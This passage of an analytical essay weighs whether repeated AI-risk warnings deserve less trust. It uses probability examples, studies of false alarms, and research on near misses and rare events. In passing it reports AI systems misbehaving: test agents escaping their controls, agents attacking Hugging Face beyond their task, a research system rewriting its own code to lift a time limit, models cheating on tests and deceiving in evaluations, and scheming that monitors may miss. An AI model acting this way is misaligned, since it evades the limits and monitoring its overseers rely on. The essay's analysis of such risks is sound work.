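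Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, agrees that the warnings are sincere but argues that they are terrible marketing, because they invite pauses and investigations just as the companies prepare to sell shares. It also observes that a whistleblower can build a good career on speaking out, and that the percentages given for the risk of extinction are guesswork.

This argument is mostly about motives. Motives don't determine whether a warning is true, so neither side's evidence shows how many warnings were false. Jones does make claims about the record, but his list mixes different kinds of outcomes. Hubinger's ten-year period does not end until 2036. "Loss of control" had already happened on a small scale at OpenAI three months before Jones wrote, and he accepts that a rogue AI might attack critical infrastructure. He also lists Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's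 plans for the metaverse, which were failed promises rather than warnings.

Defenders of the field reply that critics seldom name a specific prediction that has failed. One of them asked for examples on Twitter at the end of 2024 and received none that was both specific and refuted, although the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, most of them probably sympathetic. Most of the examples offered were proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models above a level of computing power that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. Llama 2 did no great harm, and the threshold now looks far too low. But proposing a precaution, like requiring seat belts, is different from predicting a disaster.

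That reply also weakens the forecasters' case, because if hardly any warnings were specific enough to test, a lack of failed warnings is not evidence that the forecasters were accurate. The same defender concedes that the charge would become fair if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within about ten years. In 2023, Hinton estimated that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can also be judged by 2043.

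ABC News reports that on September 12, 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could gain control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more effort into safeguards. That period ends in September 2027. Even then, people will be able to dispute whether the warning was a false alarm, because it was conditional and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed some of their work.

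The table scores seven prominent warnings by the claim that mattered most for a decision.

| Warning | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 would help people to produce abuse and disinformation (2019) | Right but about a weaker system |
| Deployed models could turn to blackmail (2025) | Not yet resolved |
| Unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would lead to serious attacks (April 2026) | Not yet resolved |
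| OpenAI's test agents were escaping their controls (May and June 2026) | Borne out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release (September 2026) | Not yet resolved |
| A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet (Amodei, due by September 2027) | Not yet resolved |
| More than a 10 percent chance of extinction (Hubinger, due by 2036) | Not yet resolved |

A critic who counts every warning without a visible disaster as a false alarm gets six out of seven, or 86 percent. Leaving out the unresolved warnings leaves two, of which one is a false alarm if the GPT-2 warning counts as false, and neither is if a defender counts it as right. These are famous cases and not a fair sample, so none of the figures estimates how reliable AI warnings are. But people can use the same seven cases to claim that nearly all AI warnings are false alarms or that none are.

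Anyone who is around in 2036 to score Hubinger's forecast will see that humanity survived, whether the true risk was 10 percent or one in a million. No one would be left to record that a warning of extinction had come true, so survival by itself is very weak evidence about whether the warning was reasonable. Better evidence has to come from smaller incidents along the way.

### Y2K and other alleged false alarms

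People who doubt AI warnings often compare them to the Y2K panic. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. When January 1, 2000 passed with little disruption, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The fault was real, and some systems that programmers had missed did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A system that processed images from American spy satellites broke down, causing days of disruption. Programmers had repaired many similar faults elsewhere, so they clearly prevented some harm.

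They may not have averted a catastrophe, however. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had spent little also had few serious problems, and he concluded that much of the money was wasted. The comparison isn't perfect, because late starters could use repairs that software suppliers had already made for others, and some depended less on computers. But it is the right kind of evidence, and it suggests that the response averted many costly faults and that the predictions of planes falling from the sky were wrong.

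By the end of 1999, most experts were fairly confident that important computer systems would keep working through the Y2K date change, but the public was slower to hear this. Someone who judged the programmers by what survivalists were saying that December would be scoring the wrong people's forecasts. Critics can make the same mistake with AI researchers when they judge a headline about a paper instead of the paper itself.

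Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues carried out the most systematic check of this kind in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of the many needless scares that critics often attribute to precautionary regulation. They collected 88 alleged false positives, cases in which governments were said to have regulated a risk that was minor or did not exist. After examining each one, they accepted only four: the American response to southern corn leaf blight, the 1976 swine flu campaign, the restrictions on saccharin, and the fear that irradiated food would harm consumers.

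The swine flu warning was a genuine false alarm. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have caused a small number of cases of a paralysing nerve disease. Researchers could classify the warning as false because the virus could have spread through the unvaccinated majority and did not.

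Most of the other 84 cases failed the check for reasons that also apply to AI. Some of the risks turned out to be real, and scientists had not yet reached a conclusion about others. In some cases no government had regulated the alleged risk, so there had been no needless regulation. In others the critics had defined the risk too narrowly or confused a false alarm with a trade-off between two real dangers.

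Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their count can't support a conclusion that strong. They started from cases that other people had complained about, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which regulators raise false alarms. They also excluded warnings that no government acted on, many of which were simply wrong. Scientists are still undecided about some of the 88 risks, and these may turn out to be nothing, so the number of genuine false alarms could end up well above four.

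## When discounting repeated warnings is rational

People who agree on which earlier warnings were false can still disagree about how much those false warnings should lower their trust in the next one. Probability theory gives an exact answer for a listener who starts with no opinion of the source. It also shows that two sensible listeners can make opposite decisions after hearing the same false alarms.

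### A listener who learns from the record

Let θ be the source's predictive value, the share of its warnings that come true in the long run. A listener who knows nothing about the source can treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. A source with predictive value θ has a probability of (1 − θ)^n of being wrong n times in a row, so after n unfulfilled warnings the listener should give each value of θ that weight. The average is then

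expected predictive value = ∫ θ(1 − θ)^n dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)^n dθ = 1 / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. It is a half before any warning, a third after one failure and a tenth after eight. If k warnings come true and n do not, the value is (k + 1) / (n + k + 2), a formula that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace.

The listener should respond for as long as this value exceeds C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss it would prevent.

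| Unfulfilled warnings | Expected predictive value | Listener with C/L of 1/10 | Listener with C/L of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Responds | Responds |
| 3 | 20% | Responds | Responds |
| 8 | 10% | Stops | Responds |
| 20 | 4.5% | Ignores | Responds |
| 98 | 1% | Ignores | Stops |

From the eighth failure to the ninety-eighth, the two listeners disagree about whether to respond, even though they have the same record and agree on how reliable the source is. Neither has made a mistake. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage and a public that bears nearly all of it could disagree in the same way, and arguing about the source's reliability would not resolve their disagreement.

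A rational listener can also give up on a good source through bad luck. If 2 percent of a source's warnings come true, the listener with a ratio of 1/100 should respond to all of them, but there is a 14 percent chance that the first 98 will all fail. A single success then raises the expected value from 1 to 2 percent, and this listener starts responding again. The other listener needs two successes after 20 failures, because the first raises the expected value only to 8.7 percent, which is below 10 percent.

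The uniform prior matters a good deal here because it assumes that half of the warnings will be true. A listener with more information should use a different prior. Suppose a listener has seen 1,000 warnings from comparable sources, of which 20 came true, and gives that record full weight. Another 98 failures then lower the expected share of true warnings only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. The listener with a ratio of 1/100 still responds, while the one with a ratio of 1/10 would not have responded even before those failures.

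The harshest count of the seven prominent AI warnings was six failures and one success. The formula then gives 2/9, or 22 percent, which is above both listeners' limits. But this number means very little, because the formula assumes that every warning in a series has the same chance of being true, and these warnings came from different people, using different methods, about different systems. The assumption is badly wrong if the danger is growing.

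### Warnings about a rising danger

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and both doses are harmless. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

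The patient was wrong to count the three warnings as failures, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose carries a 5 percent risk. Surviving it shows that the lethal dose is above 100 mg, so the second dose carries an 8 percent risk. The risk rises to 14 percent for the third dose and 33 percent for the fourth. After the patient has survived three doses, the doctor's warning is more than six times as likely to be right as it was at the start. A listener who applied the formula 1/(n + 2) would instead have lowered the expected predictive value from 50 to 20 percent.

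Alexander thinks people made the patient's mistake about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for models slightly larger than the biggest at the time. He says opponents pointed out that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, and were now worrying about 10^25. He replies that nobody knows at what level the danger begins, so each level is worth checking, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

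The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence against warnings that each gave it a low probability. Some commentators argued that Russia had not used nuclear weapons after earlier deliveries of Western arms to Ukraine, and that this refuted the people who feared escalation. Alexander compares two theories, one giving each delivery a 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear strike and the other giving it none. A listener who starts with even odds should multiply the odds of the risky theory by 0.98 after each delivery that passes without a strike. After three such deliveries, the odds are 0.94 to 1, so the probability of the risky theory has fallen only from 50 to 48.5 percent. It would take 109 to bring it down to 10 percent.

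For the same reason, weak AI systems are a poor test of warnings about strong ones. A chatbot that can't run code will not break into a company, whatever its dispositions, so its good behaviour is equally probable whether or not stronger versions would be dangerous, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. People do learn something about a system by using it over time. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it took "some assurance" from their having been deployed for a while without major surprises, but that assurance does not extend to a successor with new abilities.

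*The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers have already fallen into this trap. The first cases of AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape were clumsy and posed no threat, and the essay claims that they "inoculated" researchers against concern. It offers little evidence about what researchers believe, but anyone who concluded from a clumsy escape attempt that escapes are harmless would be reasoning like the patient.

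### How many failures the argument can excuse

Applied carelessly, this argument would excuse any number of failed predictions of disaster. Alexander limits it with the example of an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. They win several times and democracy survives. Nothing makes the danger grow from one election to the next, so her failed predictions count against her, and a listener should return to the estimate they held before she spoke.

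Listeners can also have good reason to grow more sceptical even when the danger does rise. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two theories. The first is that AI never becomes dangerous, and the second is that the danger appears at one of the next ten tenfold increases in training computation, with an equal chance at each. The risk at the first increase is then 5 percent. After nine harmless increases, the probability that AI never becomes dangerous has risen from 50 to 91 percent. The risk at the tenth increase has also risen, from 5 to 9 percent, because that is the only increase left at which the second theory allows the danger to appear. If the tenth increase is harmless too, the second theory is ruled out. A warner who then predicts danger somewhere in the following ten increases is proposing a new theory, and listeners could reasonably ask why it deserves even odds again.

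So the argument can excuse many failures, but only if the warner says in advance by what point the danger should have appeared. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the best-known warners don't do this. They object that the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares does not supply the evidence needed to support its title. They have an interest in the answer, because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their demand for testable claims is still fair.

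A warner who would treat a serious incident as strong evidence of danger must also treat a quiet year as some evidence against it. This applies even to some warners who reply that no test is possible, because a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose a warner puts the danger at 50 percent, sees a 40 percent chance of a serious incident in the coming year, and would go up to 80 percent if one occurred. A quiet year must then lower the estimate to 30 percent (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50).

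A year without incidents is stronger evidence of safety if dangerous models would reveal themselves early. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests two reasons they might. Developers retrain and replace models so often that a model with unwanted aims might expect to lose those aims before it was strong enough to take over, and so make a desperate, clumsy attempt. Models' abilities are also very uneven, so one that plans well may be poor at hiding. If there were a 60 percent chance that dangerous models would have made a visible attempt by now, seeing none would lower the probability that such models exist from 50 percent to 29 percent. The record is mixed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their task but showed no sign of trying to preserve themselves.

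### Whether the risk of misalignment rises

The drug example assumes that a large enough dose of anything is toxic. Alexander makes a similar assumption about AI, writing that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in 2500. Models could do that by 2026. But his claim is about ability, while a warning of misalignment is about what a model will do with its ability, and more capable models might be better behaved.

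Greater ability increases L, the loss from a dangerous model, and the model's behaviour affects the probability that it is dangerous. If the loss grows tenfold and the probability halves, the expected damage still grows fivefold. A sceptic who argues that warnings deserve less attention than before therefore has to show that the probability is falling faster than the loss is growing.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes almost the same assessment. More capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. The graphs are sketches that don't plot real data, so they can't show how the two rates compare.

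Researchers who look at the same misbehaviour disagree about where it is heading. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had worried that heavy reinforcement learning might produce deceptive agents with aims of their own. He lists bad signs from the first models trained this way: Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations. But in *Alignment is not solved* he concludes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current misbehaviour to a jumble of habits that make a task look successful, rather than to a coherent plan of sabotage, but expects those habits to end in catastrophe if nobody fixes them.

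Yoshua Bengio told the AI policy publication Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the year before the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and he pointed to the first signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. A rising danger would produce this shift from theory to evidence, but so would a constant danger if more researchers were looking for it with better tools.

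Some evidence points the other way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits the probabilities its author gave two years earlier for several routes to disaster. The author now thinks it increasingly unlikely, though it never seemed very likely, that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a coherent misaligned agent. Another route was that developers would reward models for results on long tasks in the world, which would favour models that gather resources and power. The author had given that a 20 to 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still thinks it is the route to watch. In a less forgiving reply, a reader argues that before 2020 pessimists expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, whereas today's models look much more like people, and that a theory that got this wrong should lose some credit.

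A direct test of the rising-risk assumption would compare copies of one model that differ only in how much they have been trained on long tasks. Researchers would give every copy the same work, disguised so that none could tell it from ordinary use. If misbehaviour increased with training, the drug example would apply to misalignment, and the harmlessness of early models would be little evidence that later ones are safe. If misbehaviour decreased, a good record would deserve more weight with each generation. Until someone runs this test on a large scale, the mixed results from comparing newer models with older ones will be hard to interpret.

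### Credit in proportion to confidence

A few terms without a dictatorship would hardly count against Penny Panic's warning if she had given it a 2 percent chance at each election, but they would discredit the warning if she had given 90 percent. In Alexander's example, a listener thinks the risk is 0.00001 percent, Penny thinks it is 90 percent, and the listener considers both views equally likely to be right. The listener's estimate falls from 45 percent before the first election to 0.09 percent after three terms without a dictatorship.

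The table applies this to other levels of confidence. It starts with even odds between the source's view and the view that there is no danger. The last column gives the number of failures in a row that would have less than a 5 percent chance if the source were right.

| Stated chance per warning | Probability that the source is right after 3 failures | After 10 failures | Failures needed for strong evidence against the source |
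|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 149 |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | 29 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 2 |

A source that gives low probabilities can raise dozens of false alarms before anyone has good grounds to complain. This is fair only if the source also gets little credit when an event it called unlikely happens. A warner who gives an event a 2 percent chance and later claims to have foreseen it is asking for the credit due to a confident forecast without having taken the risk of making one. A source that states neither a probability nor a date can't be shown to be wrong, so listeners have no reason to trust it much.

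According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He gave a deadline and left no room for doubt, so the failure should count heavily against his other forecasts of doom by a given date. The reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. In the model, a listener who stops believing Yudkowsky returns to the estimate they would have held without him, rather than to zero.

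The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* suggests that accuracy on questions that resolve quickly has so far been little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run catastrophe.

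That may be partly because the participants differed so little in accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, which did well because many questions asked about rare events that did not occur. Similarly, people who dismiss every warning will have an excellent record as long as the danger does not occur, without having shown any skill at recognising it. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, giving average probabilities of 9.7 and 24.6 percent respectively to the progress that models made on four benchmarks.

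### Sources with something to gain

A source's interests matter because they change how often it would warn if there were no danger. Suppose a company warns in 90 percent of the cases where a danger is real and, because alarm is good for business, in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 7 percent. If the company warned in only 3 percent of the cases where the danger wasn't real, the ratio would be 30 and the probability would rise to 61 percent. A source that benefits from alarm can be sincere and still have the lower ratio.

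Critics accuse AI developers of both exaggerating and downplaying the danger. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that from 1953 American cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives have found it more profitable to talk about the end of the world. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a forum post from September 2026, complains that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic marginalize warnings of existential risk and that their companies' incident reports are amateurish about safety.

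Both charges could be true, because a developer's incentives depend on the claim. A general warning about future AI costs little and makes the product sound powerful, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the laboratories' business has grown enormously through years of such warnings. Admitting that a model due for release next month deceives its users costs the developer money. Listeners should therefore discount general warnings and reassurances about current products, but they have much less reason to discount such an admission. OpenAI gave up a launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

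Governments and competitors have interests too. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Somebody who holds this view would want to keep developing AI whether or not the warnings were true, so their refusal to stop is not evidence that the warnings are false.

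Departing staff know things that outsiders don't, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists resignations and public statements of concern among the signs that might help outsiders detect a loss of control. A single resignation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies are large. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year of leaving with a public warning for reasons unrelated to any new danger. At least one will do so in 63 percent of years. Five or more would do so in fewer than one year in 250, so a cluster of resignations would be hard to attribute to chance unless the researchers had persuaded one another. What a person reports matters more than the fact that they left, because other people can check a specific claim, such as a description of a particular test.

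Campaigners are an extreme case. An organisation that exists to warn about AI will warn about the next model whether or not it is dangerous, so its warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of danger. For the same reason, the warning's failure is almost no evidence of safety, though listeners tend to overlook this.

Alexander describes making this mistake himself. Republicans had been calling Joe Biden demented since 2020. Biden performed well in a debate in 2020 and a speech in 2022, so by 2024 Alexander regarded the accusers as discredited and ignored them. He now thinks he was right about the party's political machine but wrong about Biden. A man of Biden's age has about a 4 percent chance of becoming demented each year, so the risk had reached about 8 percent over the two years Alexander wasn't paying attention, no matter who was making the accusation. The accusers'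 record was a good reason to ignore them, but not to stop watching Biden.

### When rivals hold the evidence

A competitor who would have to act on a warning is the hardest listener to convince. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses this case using two laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

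The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories fear losing their place in the race and so set their thresholds for acting on risk too high. Even compelling evidence then does not lead to joint action. The second is that a laboratory can destroy trust in everything it shares if it discloses only its most alarming results to make a warning sound more severe.

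Selective reporting can make a failed test much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a laboratory has 20 independent tests, each of which flags a dangerous model half the time and a safe one 5 percent of the time. If the laboratory runs only one test and reports a failure, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of danger. If the rival knows that the laboratory always runs all 20 and shows only one failure if it finds any, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because a safe model fails at least one test in 64 percent of cases and a dangerous model almost always does. The full record could even be evidence of safety, since exactly one failure in 20 tests is roughly 20,000 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. It is therefore reasonable for the rival to suspect selection, and to ignore the evidence altogether when a response would be expensive.

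The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. Something like this happened in 2025, when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on OpenAI's models as well as its own. It found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", though all of them behaved worryingly in some simulated settings. It also reported some concern about misuse and flattery with every model except OpenAI's o3. Anthropic had no commercial reason to single out a competitor's model for praise, which makes the rest of its report easier to believe.

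A rival may also believe the warning completely and still do nothing. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company can credibly slow down, since it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows why believing the warning is not enough to make a firm slow down. In its model, two firms can agree to develop at a reduced speed, but each learns only after a delay whether the other has cheated. If the agreed pace is half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead of three months' work at full speed. Joint racing is a stable outcome whatever the delay, but the agreement can also hold, depending on the size of the risk and the length of the delay.

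*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people hope would make the world more cautious. In a race where the loser gets almost nothing, a disaster may convince both sides that the danger is greater without giving either a reason to slow down. The race may even speed up if each side rates its own chances above its rival's. The disaster helps only if it leads to new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what the racers stand to gain. An outside observer who saw a company ignore repeated warnings might well call this a cry-wolf effect, even though the company still believed them.

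### Conditions that someone can check

A listener who wants to discount a warning because of earlier ones should be able to show that five conditions hold.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Enough of the earlier warnings have a known outcome | List them with their dates. Leave out any that are still open, and any where a halt hid the outcome |
| They came from the same source or test and concerned the same danger | Compare the claims and the methods. Count a claim that ten people repeated as one warning |
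| The earlier systems could have done the harm | Test whether they had the necessary abilities, and whether newer models misbehave more or less on the same tasks |
| The source failed more often than its own probabilities allow | Add up the probabilities it stated and compare the total with the number of warnings that came true |
| What remains is below the listener's break-even point | Combine the risk estimated without the source with whatever weight the warning still has, and compare the result with C/L |

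Under the fourth condition, a source that gave 20 unrelated warnings at 30 percent each should have been right about six times. If none came true, the discount is justified, because an accurate source would have that record only about once in 1,250 times. People most often leave out the last condition. Even when a record justifies cutting a probability from 20 percent to 4 percent, a halt can still be worthwhile for anyone whose ratio is 1/100.

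The conditions are much easier to check if the source wrote down beforehand what would count as a sign of danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method for this from intelligence agencies. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory point to a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. It proposes seven indicators, including scheming. A critic who wants to discount such a list can count how many of the behaviours have appeared. If none has, the critic still needs to ask whether anyone would have noticed. Apollo Research reminds policymakers that failing to find evidence of scheming does not strictly show that a model doesn't scheme.

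OpenAI's staff dismissed an alert from a monitoring tool two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company could check all five conditions for that tool, because it has the logs of every earlier alert and knows what it would have lost by pausing. Nobody can yet check even the first condition for a forecast of human extinction by 2036. A listener can still doubt the forecast because the argument for it is poor or because the forecaster gains by it, but not because the forecaster has been wrong about it before.

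## When discounting is systematically biased

Listeners are biased when they consistently give warnings less weight, or more, than the source's record and the stakes justify. One wrong decision doesn't prove bias, because even a rational listener can give up on a good source after a run of bad luck. Biased errors mostly go in the same direction, so better luck doesn't correct them. Psychologists have found several mental habits that could produce such errors. Their experiments were about hurricanes, gambles and suitcases instead of AI models, so each result applies to AI only as far as the situations match.

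### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. An article for PreventionWeb gives the examples of a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city and trees that happen to shield a house from a mudslide.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In a later experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt less at risk and chose a riskier option, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

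That gap between feeling and estimate is the best evidence that the participants were biased and not simply learning. A near miss contains both good and bad news, and invented numbers can show how they combine. Suppose a part can break off a rocket during launch, and a break may destroy the rocket. An engineer starts with no opinion about how likely a break is or how likely a break is to destroy the rocket, and updates both probabilities with Laplace's formula.

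| Record | Chance of a break next time | Chance that a break is fatal | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launches, no breaks | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 11 launches, no breaks | 7.7% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 11 launches, one harmless break | 15.4% | 33% | 5.1% |

After the harmless break, the engineer should think that each break is less likely to do harm but that the next launch is riskier. An engineer who counts the break as another success will wrongly conclude that the next launch is safer.

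*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) looked for the same effect in responses to storms. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), near misses made both professional risk experts and the general public less inclined to take protective action. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later dangers when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened are less easily reassured.

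AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal", but studies of real accidents are more mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm injuries, cites several studies in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and several in which they became less cautious. It cites three of these studies for both findings. Managers also seem to influence how people respond to near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which NASA recorded near misses better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

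AI developers often have to interpret incidents that did no damage. For example, an AI system that the company Sakana built to do scientific research tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. An engineer could take this as proof that such attempts are harmless, or as proof that a model will try to remove a limit that gets in its way. The lack of damage supports the first reading only if the same attempt by a more capable model would also have been harmless.

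### Rare events learned from experience

People also treat a rare danger differently depending on whether they read its probability or learn it from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, each of which produced a random payoff, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one for real money. The table gives the results for three of the six choices.

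| First option | Second option | Chose the second after reading | Chose the second after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 for certain | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 25% chance of gaining 3 | 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losses resembles a deploy-or-halt decision, with the certain loss of 3 standing for a halt and the possible loss of 32 for the disaster. The two options break even when the chance of disaster is 9.4 percent. The actual chance was 10 percent, so the certain loss was slightly better on average. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who had sampled the buttons took the gamble.

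Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an event that has a 10 percent probability on each press. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

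Taking the gamble wasn't necessarily irrational for a student who had never seen the large loss and did not know it was possible. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for unlucky samples, which Fox and Hadar had said explain the whole effect. Hertwig and colleagues also found that the later half of a student's presses predicted 75 percent of the final choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half. Since a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, people who rely on recent results will underweight it even if they have seen a large sample.

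AI developers have both descriptions of the risk, in the estimates they read, and experience of what happens after each release. When people have both, experience tends to influence their choices more. Given a choice between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people at first mostly take the certain loss, but they come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

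If each release had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, a company would have an 82 percent chance of making 20 releases without an incident, so most managers would have seen only successes. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar gap between doctors and parents. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine. Parents who read this figure worry, but few doctors have ever seen a case. In AI, people who have seen only releases without incidents often decide whether to make the next one.

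### Searchers who stop finding rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

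The effect is very strong for the rarest targets. Players of an airport-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A searcher can rationally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose someone searching bags for weapons has a d′ of 3.0 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. When half of the bags contain a weapon, the best threshold is 1.5 and the searcher misses 7 percent of the weapons. When only 1 percent of the bags contain one, the best threshold is 3.03 and even a rational searcher misses 51 percent. But if a missed weapon is a hundred times as bad as a needless search, the best threshold in the 1 percent case is 1.5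 again. A searcher who knew those stakes and still missed half of the weapons would be biased.

People searching for targets seem to take account of the stakes, but not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards than the others. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

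Part of the effect comes from a higher threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, only one of which worked. Searchers found more rare targets after short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. They also raised more false alarms, which is consistent with a lower threshold. Inattention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

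At an AI company, the prevalence effect is a risk for the people who read logs. If each breach that Anthropic found came from a single evaluation run, such runs were about seventy times rarer than the cutoff for the rarest items in the airport game. A person who read transcripts at random would almost certainly become inattentive long before finding one. Automated monitoring doesn't remove the risk, because the people who check the alerts can still get bored. The effect matters much less to an executive who reads a report about one failed test, because somebody else has already found the failure.

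### The Lemoine effect

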